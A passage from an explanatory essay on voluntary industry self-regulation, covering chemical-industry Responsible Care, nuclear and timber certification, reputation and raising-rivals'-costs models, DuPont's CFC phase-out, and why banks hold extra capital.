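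If the programme did cut accidents but not pollution, the accident model offers a good explanation. In that model, λ is the share of the damage the firm bears, and its first $1m of safety spending saves it $5λ million in expected losses. An explosion wrecks the firm's own equipment, stops production and brings compensation claims and higher insurance premiums, so λ is high. Toxic releases mostly harm the neighbours, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the data, so λ is low. The same formula applies to pollution if D·p(s) stands for the harm from releases.

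Suppose λ is 80 percent for accidents. The firm would do best to spend $27.7m on safety, but its managers have never thought hard about it and spend the legal minimum of $10m. If signing an annual safety report makes the chief executive look into it, the firm can raise its spending to that level, cut the chance of an accident from 6.1 to 2.5 percent and end up $10.8m better off. Now suppose λ is 10 percent for pollution. The first $1m of spending saves the firm only $0.5m, so the spending is unprofitable however carefully managers consider it.

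Finger and Gamper-Rabindran make much the same argument. They call the programme an "attention correction device" and say that plants can often reduce accidents through better management, while cutting pollution usually takes new equipment. If this is right, a programme without penalties can help firms avoid mistakes that cost them money, but it cannot make them pay to protect outsiders. The accident evidence is weak, however, so the difference this argument is meant to explain may not exist.

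### Bringing in outside auditors

By 2002 the American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had concluded that the programme needed to change. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of its original activities by then, up from 13 percent in 1988. The programme may have softened or delayed new rules, but it did not prevent them. Because the law now required much of what had been voluntary, firms could no longer stand out by belonging to the programme.

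The association made independent certification compulsory. From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited auditor to inspect its headquarters and plants, with the first round due by the end of 2007 and renewal every three years. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

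Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at others. They found that certification had no discernible effect. An early draft had apparently shown a decline in emissions, which Li and colleagues cite in their 2014 paper, but that finding was gone by the end of 2013. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

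One likely reason is that certification did not require a particular level of emissions. A firm had to show auditors that it had a management system, with targets and procedures for meeting them, and that it was making progress. Some evidence suggests that this kind of certification can still reduce pollution. It comes from ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants with the ISO 14001 certificate cut pollution more than plants without it. But those plants had chosen to seek the certificate, whereas members of Responsible Care had to get one or leave the association. Firms that volunteer for an audit may be the ones already planning to improve.

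### Who joins when nobody is thrown out

A programme without expulsion can attract the firms least likely to follow its codes, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose membership brings any firm $3m in goodwill, and following the codes would cost a careful firm $1m and a dirty one $5m. If an inspector can expel firms that do not comply, the dirty firm stays out, because joining and complying would lose it $2m. If nobody checks, it joins, does nothing and keeps the $3m. The careful firm could also ignore the codes and save its $1m. As outsiders learn that they can tell little about a firm from its membership, the goodwill shrinks, perhaps to $0.5m, and even a firm that would never have cheated would lose money by joining and complying.

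Responsible Care's members were dirtier than average, but adverse selection does not fully explain why. The trade association behind the program was more than a century old and imposed the codes on firms that already belonged. King and Lenox found little sign that dirty firms joined after 1990 or that clean ones left. Large polluters probably had other reasons to belong, such as lobbying. The record fits the free-riding explanation better than the adverse selection one.

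Other associations did more to enforce their codes. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on a comparison of four such programmes that Lenox and Nash published the year before, and treats adverse selection and free-riding as basic obstacles to self-regulation. Nash's earlier account shows how much the rules differed around 2000.

| Trade association | Code compulsory for members? | Outside check | Penalty for refusing |
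|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical manufacturers | Yes | Optional, by a team that included industry managers | Pressure from other members |
| Chemical distributors | Yes | Compulsory, by an independent company | Loss of membership |
| Forest and paper companies | Yes | Optional | Expulsion possible |
| Textile manufacturers | No, about a third took part | None | None |

The association of distributors, which buy chemicals in bulk and resell them, ended the memberships of three firms in 1995 because they would not send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It later ended nine more because firms refused on-site inspections. The association could be strict because Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors, and many distributors preferred one common inspection to a separate one from every supplier. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known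 companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. Holtmaat and colleagues found a similar pattern between countries. A national association was more likely to adopt Responsible Care if its members exported to countries that already had it.

But the distributors expelled firms for refusing inspection, not for polluting, and Nash knew of no study that had measured whether their stricter rules led to better results. Canadian officials told Moffet and colleagues that expelling a firm ends their influence over it, though its next accident will still hurt every other firm. The Canadian association had asked only one company to leave, for neglecting its duty to consult the public. One company received the largest penalty anyone had ever faced under Canada's federal environmental law while it was a member.

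### The nuclear comparison

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses how safely each of them runs its plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, in a 1994 book on the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike the chemical association, the institute could also turn to a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute passed its assessment to the commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

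This suggests that inspection works when someone with the power to close a plant acts on the results. The chemical industry's experience after 2005 is consistent with that. It added inspection but little penalty, and neither emissions nor accidents measurably changed. King and Lenox only hypothesize that self-regulation needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

The evidence for this is thin. Rees's book studies one industry, and there are no similar utilities outside the institute to compare its members with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is typical of concentrated industries, where almost every firm joins such a programme at the same time. Rees also noted that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, which made free-riding easier to spot, and that government regulation limited competition among nuclear companies. A utility that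 will not lose its customers to a cheaper, less careful rival can spend more on safety without much risk to its business, and we cannot tell from this case whether that mattered more than the threat of a shutdown.

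## Will customers pay for safety they cannot see?

A nuclear utility may be able to afford extra safety because its customers cannot switch to another supplier. A firm with competitors can recover the cost only if customers accept a higher price, and they usually cannot see what they would be paying for. For example, a lumber buyer cannot tell from a plank whether the logging company left trees standing beside a stream.

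### What keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a seller that cares only about money will deliver the quality it promised if no court can force it to. They assume that once the seller cheats one customer, all customers find out and never trust it again. Even so, the seller will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product, because it then has no profit on future sales to lose. The seller keeps its promise only if it expects to lose more in future profits than it can gain by cheating once.

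Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, turns this into a formula for the price. Let c(q) be the cost of making a product of quality q, c(q₀) the cost of the worst product the seller could get away with, and r the interest rate between one purchase and the next. An honest seller earns p − c(q) now and at every later purchase, which is worth (1 + r)/r times that amount today. A cheat earns p − c(q₀) once. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

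p ≥ c(q) + r·[c(q) − c(q₀)].

Suppose a careful product costs $100 to make and a careless one $80, customers buy once a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. A seller must then charge at least $101 for careful production to be as profitable as cheating. At that price, a careful seller earns $1 a year from each customer, which is worth $21 today, and a seller who passes off the careless product as careful earns the same $21 once. At $100.50, careful production would be worth $10.50 and cheating $20.50. Customers who understand this will refuse to buy a supposedly careful product for less than $101. Klein and Leffler compare the extra dollar to "protection money".

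The extra dollar does not necessarily make the careful firm unusually profitable. In Shapiro's model, a new firm has no reputation, so it must sell its $100 product for $80 at first, and the later $1 a year is a 5 percent return on that $20 loss. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms compete for the premium by spending on things they could not resell, such as a sign, a fitted carpet or an advertising campaign. Customers who cannot see a product's safety and do not know the seller's costs can still see this spending and take it as a signal that the seller has a lot to lose.

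### How large the premium has to be

A premium of 1 percent sounds easy to earn, but it depends on favourable assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Premium the careful seller needs |
|---|---|
| None | $1 |
| The law bans products that cost less than $90 to make | $0.50 |
| The owner discounts future profits at 25 percent a year | $5 |
| Customers have a 10 percent chance each year of noticing that the seller cheats | $10 |
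| Customers buy once every ten years | $12.60 |
| The seller has a 50 percent chance each year of losing its customers to a newer product | $22 |
| Customers have a 1 percent chance each year of noticing that the seller cheats | $100 |

An impatient owner needs a larger premium to stay honest because future profits matter less to them. If patient competitors have set the price at $101, an owner who discounts future profits at 25 percent values staying honest at $5 and will take the $21 from cheating instead.

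Rapid product turnover has the same effect when it makes customers likely to leave however the seller behaves. If the seller has a 50 percent chance of losing a customer each year, a premium of $1 a year from that customer is worth only about $1.90 today. Frequent purchases encourage honesty only if customers return to the same seller. Klein and Leffler also consider a firm whose last day of business everyone knows. The firm will cheat on its last sale, so customers will pay only for the worst quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before that, and the same reasoning removes the incentive to be honest all the way back to the first sale. A premium can still keep the firm honest if customers do not know the date.

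The most serious difficulty is that customers rarely notice when safety is missing. Shapiro mentions safety features as something buyers may fail to judge even after using a product. If a careful product costs $100 to make and a careless one costs $80, and a missing precaution shows up only in an accident that happens about once in a century, the careful seller has to charge $200. A customer who would pay $30 more for the careful product would buy it at $101 but not at $200, so the market may offer only the careless one.

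A legal minimum lowers the price premium needed to deter a firm from cheating on quality. Suppose a good product costs $100 to make, and the law raises the cost of making the worst permitted product from $80 to $90. A firm that cheats then saves $10 instead of $20, and the necessary premium halves. Shapiro points out that such a rule helps customers who want high quality but removes cheap products that others would have preferred. A legal minimum can therefore help reputation sustain safety above that minimum.

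### Customers who want to protect other people

So far customers have cared about quality for their own benefit, but much safety spending protects people who never buy the product. *Toward a theoretical model of voluntary overcompliance* (Arora and Gangopadhyay, 1995) assumes that some customers will pay more for a product that pollutes less. *On the Emergence of Overcompliance with Endogenous Environmental Standards and Patronising Consumers* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2012) describes that model and builds a similar one, in which two firms choose how clean to be and then compete on price.

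Suppose there are 70 customers, and the amounts they would pay for each unit of cleanliness are spread evenly from $0 to $70. Each buys at most one product. One firm's product has two units of cleanliness and the other's has one, and only the cleaner technology costs money. In Lambertini and Tampieri's model, the cleaner firm charges $40 and sells to the 40 customers who value cleanliness most. The dirtier firm charges $10 and sells to 20 others, and 10 people buy nothing. The cleaner firm takes in $1,600 before paying for its technology, and the dirtier firm takes in $200.

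If the dirtier firm became as clean as its rival, customers would buy whichever product was cheaper, and the two firms would cut prices until neither made a profit. Firms therefore have a reason to differ, and one of them may exceed the legal standard even if it doesn't fear a new law. A stricter standard can lead the cleaner firm to improve further, because the standard forces the dirtier firm to improve and the cleaner firm wants to stay ahead. If the firms compete on quantity instead of price, competition is softer and both may exceed the standard.

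Lambertini and Tampieri object that Arora and Gangopadhyay took the legal standard as given and left out the damage from pollution. A bigger problem for this mechanism is that customers in both models know exactly how clean each product is and are willing to pay more for a cleaner one. One person's purchase makes almost no difference to a river, so a real customer who cares about the river may still leave others to pay the extra.

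### Two labels for timber

Forestry is a good test because buyers cannot see how a forest was managed and rarely know which forest their timber came from. Klein and Leffler assume that customers can identify the seller. When they cannot, a firm that cheats harms the whole industry's reputation, as happened with chemicals, and a careful firm has no reputation of its own to protect.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) tried to solve both problems with a label. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) traces its origin to the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, where governments failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. The FSC was founded the next year to pursue that goal through the market. Its ten principles cover the environment and the rights of workers and indigenous people. Independent certifiers audit a forest before approving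 it, inspect it every year of the certificate's five-year life, and can withdraw the certificate if the owner does not correct faults. Separate certificates for sawmills, manufacturers and traders let a buyer trace the wood from the forest to the shop.

The American forestry industry began its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in 1994, aimed mainly at a public that had lost confidence in the industry. Nash reports that in opinion polls commissioned by forestry executives, about 55 percent of people said the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. The government had also listed the northern spotted owl as a threatened species in 1990, which ended logging on about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest. The board of the industry's trade association concluded that advertising would not be enough and companies had to change their behaviour, but its code did not at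 first require outside audits.

A second label makes it harder for buyers to use the first as a signal. Suppose buyers would pay $6 more per cubic metre for timber known to meet strict rules, and $2 more for timber known to meet loose ones. Following the strict rules costs a forest owner $5 per cubic metre, and following the loose rules costs $2. If buyers cannot tell the labels apart and half the labelled timber comes from each, they will pay $4 extra for either. Owners who follow the strict rules then lose $1 per cubic metre, while those who follow the loose rules gain $2. The same adverse selection threatens a trade association that never expels anyone.

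The example exaggerates if the industry's label also required real effort, and there is some evidence that it did. Blackman and colleagues cite an American study in which landowners with either label protected biodiversity better than those with none. But the study did not account for the possibility that owners who already protected biodiversity better were more likely to seek a label.

### Large buyers instead of shoppers

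Much of the pressure for certified timber came through companies that buy in bulk. In *Governing through Markets* (2004), Cashore, Auld and Newsom describe how environmental campaigners turned to retailers. After protests against its timber purchases, Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood.

A large retailer removes several of the obstacles in Klein and Leffler's model. It buys often, knows its suppliers, and can demand a certificate before it signs a contract. A sawmill that loses such a customer loses a large part of its sales at once. Unlike most timber companies, the retailer also has a brand that campaigners can attack, and they have to persuade only one purchasing department instead of millions of shoppers. However, a retailer that wants to avoid protests needs a certificate that campaigners will accept, and such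 a certificate does not always mean that the forest is well managed.

The pattern is similar in textiles, where Nash reports that firms that joined the industry's voluntary code tended to supply The Gap, Eddie Bauer and Levi's, which had codes of their own. Blackman and colleagues report that forest owners in Durango, in northern Mexico, wanted FSC certificates so that they could sell in Europe. In southern Mexico, the main influence was the government, which lacked the money and staff to enforce its forestry rules and saw certification as a way to make up for this. It offered owners financial and regulatory incentives to get certified.

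### Who pays for the certificate

Supporters of forest certification expected owners to earn higher prices or to find buyers and loans more easily, but the results have been uneven. A systematic review, *Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification*, classed 50 percent of the effects on economic viability as positive, 33 percent as negative and 17 percent as mixed. Economic viability covers more than price, so a positive effect may not mean that buyers paid a premium.

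A certificate can be worthwhile even without a higher price if it gives a forest owner better access to buyers. The owner may pay for audits to keep a large customer, for example. But once most suppliers have the certificate, it no longer sets any of them apart, and the retailer has little reason to pay extra for it. The forest owner then bears the cost unless someone else covers it.

In Mexico, the World Bank, the Ford and Packard foundations and government incentives covered some of the cost of early forest certification. Even so, of at least 100 forest operations that had obtained FSC certificates since 1996, only 48 had active ones when Blackman and colleagues wrote. Some owners may have stopped logging or lost their outside funding, so this does not prove that certification was unprofitable. But if certified wood had reliably sold at a higher price, more owners would probably have kept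 their certificates.

### What certification changed in the forest

As with Responsible Care, comparing certified forests with uncertified ones can mislead, because owners who already manage their forests well have to change little to get a certificate. Early campaigners in Mexico deliberately approached such owners. Blackman and colleagues found that certified operations there averaged about 19,200 hectares, compared with about 3,200 for uncertified ones. The certified operations were also farther from cities, and remote forests usually face less pressure from farming and building.

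To separate the effect of the certificate from these differences, Blackman and colleagues followed 64 certified and 2,946 uncertified operations from 2001 to 2012, using satellite images of forest loss in 30-metre squares. They compared each operation with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stayed constant, such as a good manager. They then repeated the analysis with only the uncertified operations most similar to the certified ones, and again with only operations that were certified at some point.

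They found no significant effect of certification on deforestation in any of these comparisons. Their best estimates were that certification increased clearing by 18 to 33 percent of the usual rate, but differences of that size could easily be chance. The estimates are also consistent with certification having cut clearing by up to about a third. There was little clearing to prevent, since the average operation lost only about 0.1 percent of its area a year. Some certificates covered only part of an operation, which would dilute any benefit. Blackman and colleagues' published version (2018) reached the same conclusion.

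Other careful studies have had mixed results. Blackman and colleagues cite one in Indonesian Borneo in which FSC certification reduced deforestation but left more small gaps in the forest. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no reduction in deforestation, and one in Sweden found no improvement in compliance with rules on the most valuable habitats.

Auditors' records are another source of evidence, because they list what an owner must fix to get or keep a certificate. Auditors made more than 1,000 requests to 35 Mexican operations, mostly about minor procedural matters. But in 129 certified operations across 21 countries, most requests called for real changes on the ground. Certification therefore seems to improve some forests and mainly to confirm that others were already well run.

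The most favourable evidence concerns animals. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues paired seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with the nearest similar uncertified ones. Their 474 automatic cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 mammal species.

| Mammals | Encounter rate in certified concessions, relative to uncertified |
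|---|---|
| All species | 1.5 times |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30 to 100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10 to 30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |

The pattern fits a difference in hunting, because hunters prefer large animals, whose populations recover more slowly. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest. Certified companies close old roads, forbid the transport of wild meat, give workers access to other meat and send out patrols. The researchers also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions.

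The study compares concessions at one point in time and does not track them from before certification. Zwerts and colleagues matched them on factors such as elevation and distance to roads and villages, but not on how well the companies had been run beforehand. The seven certified concessions belonged to only five companies, which may always have controlled hunting better. One certified company refused access. Animals that move around more are also photographed more often, which can make them seem more numerous, though this is unlikely to explain such large differences in all three of the heavier groups. Utrecht University's page on the study lists among the funders two branches of the conservation group WWF and a programme that promotes certified logging, so an independent replication would be useful.

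The African and Mexican results can both be correct, because satellite images don't show hunting and a forest can lose its elephants without losing its trees. Certification may also work better against hunting than against deforestation, because auditors can check whether a company has closed a road or sent out patrols, and the company controls both. Much deforestation comes from farming, and a timber certificate does little to make farming less profitable.

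Broader reviews only partly settle whether certification protects forests. Matias and colleagues (2024), in *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity*, combined studies from around the world and found more plant species in certified areas, while the effect on mammals depended on the species. *Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification* classed 54 percent of the effects on deforestation as positive and 46 percent as neutral. That count may be too favourable if it includes studies that did not account for which owners chose to join. The Green Climate Fund's *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (2025) was stricter, looking for evaluations in developing countries that could show cause and effect. It found 45 on certification and land ownership together, but so few sound studies of certification that it calculated an average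 effect only for land reforms. More than 30 years after the FSC began, timber buyers who pay extra for its label still have little firm evidence of how much difference their money makes.

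## Who gains when a firm asks for stricter rules?

A firm whose customers will not pay extra for safety can still recover the cost if the law makes its competitors take the same precautions. The competitors that used to undercut it then have higher costs too, so the market price rises whether or not customers notice the added safety. Raising rivals' costs can even leave the firm richer than if nobody had taken precautions, provided it can meet the rule much more cheaply than they can.

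### Why a costly rule can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. With predatory pricing, the large firm loses money first and may never earn it back. A competitor whose costs rise cuts its output at once, so the large firm can charge more or sell more even if the competitor survives. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can shut competitors out while costing the large firm almost nothing.

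In one model, a dominant firm competes with many small ones. Asking for stricter rules is sure to be profitable for the dominant firm if the rules raise the price at which it can sell its current output by more than they raise its average cost. This condition is easiest to meet when customers keep buying despite higher prices.

The same logic works with two firms. Suppose they sell an identical product, the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given. If their unit costs are c₁ and c₂, the first firm earns q₁·(100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) and does best to produce (100 − q₂ − c₁)/2. The second firm reasons the same way, and solving the two equations together gives

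q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3.

The first firm's margin per unit also equals q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared. If both firms have unit costs of $20, each sells 26.7 units and earns about $711.

Now suppose a safety rule adds $4 to the leader's unit cost and $16 to its rival's. The leader's output rises to 29.3 units and its profit to about $860, while the rival's profit falls to about $300. The price rises by $6.67, which is more than the leader's extra $4 per unit.

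In general, if the rule adds a to the leader's unit cost and b to the rival's, the price rises by (a + b)/3. The leader's margin therefore changes by

(a + b)/3 − a = (b − 2a)/3,

which is positive only if b is more than twice a. A small cost advantage is not enough to make a rule profitable.

| Situation | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm takes the precaution | $46.67 | $711 | $711 |
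| Only the leader does, at $4 a unit | $48.00 | $576 | $784 |
| A rule costs each firm $4 a unit | $49.33 | $642 | $642 |
| A rule costs the leader $4 and the rival $8 | $50.67 | $711 | $514 |
| A rule costs the leader $4 and the rival $16 | $53.33 | $860 | $300 |

The table also shows when this motive can make voluntary safety spending worthwhile. A leader that takes the precaution before any rule exists gives up $135. If the rule in the last row then passes, its profit rises by $284. Suppose the leader must start early both to meet the rule for $4 and for any rule to pass. Starting early pays if the chance of getting the rule is at least about 48 percent.

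Once the leader has started, the twofold condition no longer applies. The rule adds nothing to the leader's costs, so the leader gains from any rule that raises its rival's costs. Even a rule that leaves both firms with the same $4 cost raises the leader's profit from $576 to $642. But the leader would have earned $711 if neither firm had taken on the cost, so the prospect of an equal rule gives a profit-minded firm no reason to go first.

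Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerns costs that grow with output. The result can change when a rule imposes a fixed cost instead. If the rule requires an annual audit that costs $200 whatever a firm's size, neither firm in the example changes its output and both lose $200. The leader gains only if the audit drives out a smaller competitor or keeps a new one from entering.

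The other feature is the number of competitors and whether the rule covers them. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, derives the condition for the leader to gain when a domestic rule does not reach foreign firms in the market. With one such firm added to the example, the rival's cost must rise by more than three times as much as the leader's. With two, it must rise by more than four times as much, so the leader in the last row only breaks even. Adding domestic competitors lowers the threshold. If ten firms are all subject to the rule, the other nine firms' costs need to rise on average only about 11 percent more than the leader's.

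### Will the leader get its rule?

The rival can lobby too. In the example, once the leader has taken the precaution, the $16 rule would cost the rival $484 and earn the leader $284, so the rival would pay more to stop the rule than the leader would to pass it. In Kennard's model, where firms offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, the industry's combined lobbying usually weakens regulation for this reason. A leader's lobbying can strengthen a rule that the policymaker already wants, but it cannot get a rule adopted if the policymaker sees no value in it.

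Grey (2018), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In the model, two identical firms decide whether to buy a technology that eliminates their pollution. The government then sets a pollution tax, weighing public welfare against the firms' political donations. For a range of technology costs, one firm buys the technology and lobbies for a high tax, while the other keeps its old equipment and lobbies for a low one. The clean firm wins the lobbying contest because it gains more from each increase in the tax than the dirty firm loses.

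If the government ignores donations, the tax equals the damage that a unit of pollution does. If it gives a dollar of donations a quarter of the weight of a dollar of public welfare, the tax is a third higher. In some cases the clean firm invests only because it expects the higher tax, and both firms would have stayed dirty without lobbying. Grey shows that lobbying leaves society better off in those cases, even though the tax exceeds the damage.

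The two models give different results mainly because their assumptions about customers differ. Grey's main results assume that customers buy almost the same amount whatever the price, so a tax mostly moves sales from one firm to the other. In Kennard's model, higher prices drive customers away, and the industry as a whole loses. Supporting strict rules out of self-interest should therefore work best for firms whose customers will keep buying when prices rise.

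### Who has gained, and who has lobbied

Some firms can gain even when the rules are the same for all. In *Predation through Regulation* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1987), Bartel and Thomas studied how American workplace-safety and environmental rules affected wages and profits. Earlier research had shown that inspectors enforced the rules more vigorously against some firms than others, depending on their size, their region and whether their workers were unionised. Bartel and Thomas found that large, unionised firms in the northern "Frostbelt" gained wealth at the expense of small, non-union firms in the southern "Sunbelt".

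This is evidence about who gained, and a firm can gain from a rule it never wanted. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy requirement that the state's voters approved in 2004. According to Kennard, Xcel then met the requirement with little effort and took market share from older gas-fired plants, which the rule burdened more. In 2007 Xcel joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement. The company may also have decided that opposing a popular policy was pointless, but its switch after learning what the rule cost its competitors fits the theory well.

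The aluminium industry split in a similar way over a 2009 bill that would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power to cover nearly 70 percent of its smelting, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda had a single smelter, powered by a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

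To see whether this was typical, Kennard collected data on 8,216 publicly traded American firms and counted a firm as a supporter if it both reported lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. The supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy* estimates that supporters made up at least about 35 percent of the firms that lobbied. Firms were more likely to support the bill if a larger share of their competitors were in areas with coal reserves or coal-fired electricity, where cutting emissions would cost more. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the probability of supportive lobbying was about 70 percent above the usual rate. Whether the firm itself was in a coal area made little difference.

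Kennard calls the estimates purely correlational. Another reason for caution is that firms in the same industry have nearly the same competitors, so the measure varies mostly between industries, which differ in many other ways. Missing data also reduced the two main analyses to 531 and about 2,700 firms.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The best-known case concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat, but it resisted restrictions for the next decade. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and its support helped bring about the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop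 production altogether.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that economic self-interest was an important reason for DuPont's support of restrictions on CFCs. By the mid-1980s CFCs earned DuPont little. An American ban on most aerosol uses had left the industry with too many factories, and prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than a decade. Substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because the chemical was a small part of their costs, a condition Salop and Scheffman identified as favourable.

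DuPont's research spending rose and fell with the prospect of regulation. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that the company spent about $70m on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, when it faced its first wave of restrictions. It withdrew funding in the early 1980s, after the scientific case weakened and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. It revived the programme in 1986 and spent more than $45m in 1989 alone.

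DuPont gave a different account. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the 1988 decision, and its chairman said the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. The timing lends this some support, since DuPont announced the phase-out within a week of a scientific panel's report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the real decision came in 1986, when managers understood the commercial consequences of switching to substitutes.

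But in 1986 DuPont's own scientists had also calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and the company expected strict American rules if it did nothing. Scientific evidence, fear of a domestic law and profit all gave DuPont reason to make the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered most. Grey, who uses DuPont as a leading example, claims only that profit was probably one of several motives.

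It is also unclear how far DuPont was trying to hurt its main competitors. Falkner notes that the British company ICI and the French company Atochem also had the money and experience to develop substitutes, and DuPont urged other large producers to follow its lead. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not master the substitutes' more complicated chemistry. The large firms moved together from a crowded market to one with fewer sellers. Salop and Scheffman's theory allows for this, since a rule that raises every producer's costs equally can still raise the industry's profits if newcomers cannot enter and customers keep buying.

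The profits were less certain than DuPont had hoped. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone, and set an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Electronics firms, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, changed their manufacturing methods instead of waiting for a replacement chemical. A firm that asks for a strict rule cannot be sure that legislators won't go further than it wants.

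### Telling the motives apart

A firm that takes precautions because it believes in them loses customers to competitors that do not, so it also has reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Its executives will talk about a level playing field, and so will those of a firm that wants to burden its competitors. This is one reason accusations of regulatory capture against AI companies are hard to settle. Outsiders rarely see the internal discussions that would show which motive a firm has.

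The leader's motive may not matter when judging the rule. In the example, the $16 rule costs customers about $333 through higher prices and lower sales, and the two firms about $261 combined. If it prevents more than about $595 of harm to outsiders, society gains, even if the leader cares only about its own profit. However, the leader would profit just as much if the rule prevented no harm, so its support is not evidence that the rule is worth having.

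Motive matters more for predicting what a firm will do next, such as whether it will still support a rule that has stopped being profitable. One useful test of motive is whether the firm backs rules that bind it tightly too, since it loses nothing by supporting a rule it already meets. Suppose it asks for a rule that would add $8 to its own unit cost and $10 to its only rival's. Its profit would fall from $711 to $608, so a wish for market share cannot explain the request. The firm could still be trying to avoid something worse, though. DuPont, for example, preferred the Montreal compromise to an American law that would probably have required a faster phase-out.

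The details of the rule a firm wants often reveal more than its general position. When governments were phasing out CFCs, DuPont and ICI each took a view of what was technically possible that matched what it was preparing to sell. DuPont supported ending CFCs but argued against early limits on HCFCs, which it planned to use to meet up to 40 percent of future demand. It reasonably warned that without HCFCs, customers would keep using CFCs for longer. ICI, which had invested more decisively in ozone-safe substitutes called HFCs, told the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. According to Falkner, European governments then began to press for tighter limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted.

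Another test is whether the firm still supports the rule when its competitors get help to comply. A firm that wants everyone to be careful should welcome subsidies for laggards, longer deadlines for small companies or free access to its own safety technology. If it wants an advantage, it should lose interest, as it does in Kennard's model. Making compliance cheaper for the weaker firm can even lead to a less strict rule in that model, because the leader lobbies less. DuPont never faced the toughest version of this test, which would have been having to share its technology. When governments revised the Montreal Protocol in 1990, they set up a fund to help developing countries switch, but they rejected a requirement that producers license the substitutes to others.

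## Why do banks hold more capital than the rules demand?

A bank's main safety precaution is capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Banks publish both how much capital they hold and the legal minimum, so their voluntary effort is easier to measure than a chemical plant's or a logging company's. Shareholders would often rather replace some of that capital with borrowed money, because interest payments reduce the bank's tax bill and depositors accept low rates when the government insures their deposits.

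Most large banks hold well over the minimum amount of capital, although Berger, DeYoung and colleagues report that many researchers expected them to stay close to it. The Basel Accord, a set of international rules that US regulators applied from the end of 1990, required banks to hold the best kind of capital (mostly shareholders' equity) worth at least 4 percent of their assets, with safer assets counting for less. According to the European Central Bank's *Bank capital in Europe and the US* (2007), the largest listed American banks averaged 11.1 percent between 1991 and 2004, and the largest European ones 8.2 percent.

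### A margin for bad luck

Part of the gap may be a safety margin like the one at wastewater plants. Capital falls whenever borrowers default, and under a 1991 American law supervisors must step in when it falls too low. Banks also needed extra capital to merge. Total capital, a broader measure, had to reach 8 percent, but supervisors were likely to approve a merger only if the combined bank would have more than 10 percent. Some capital that looks voluntary was therefore held to get mergers approved.

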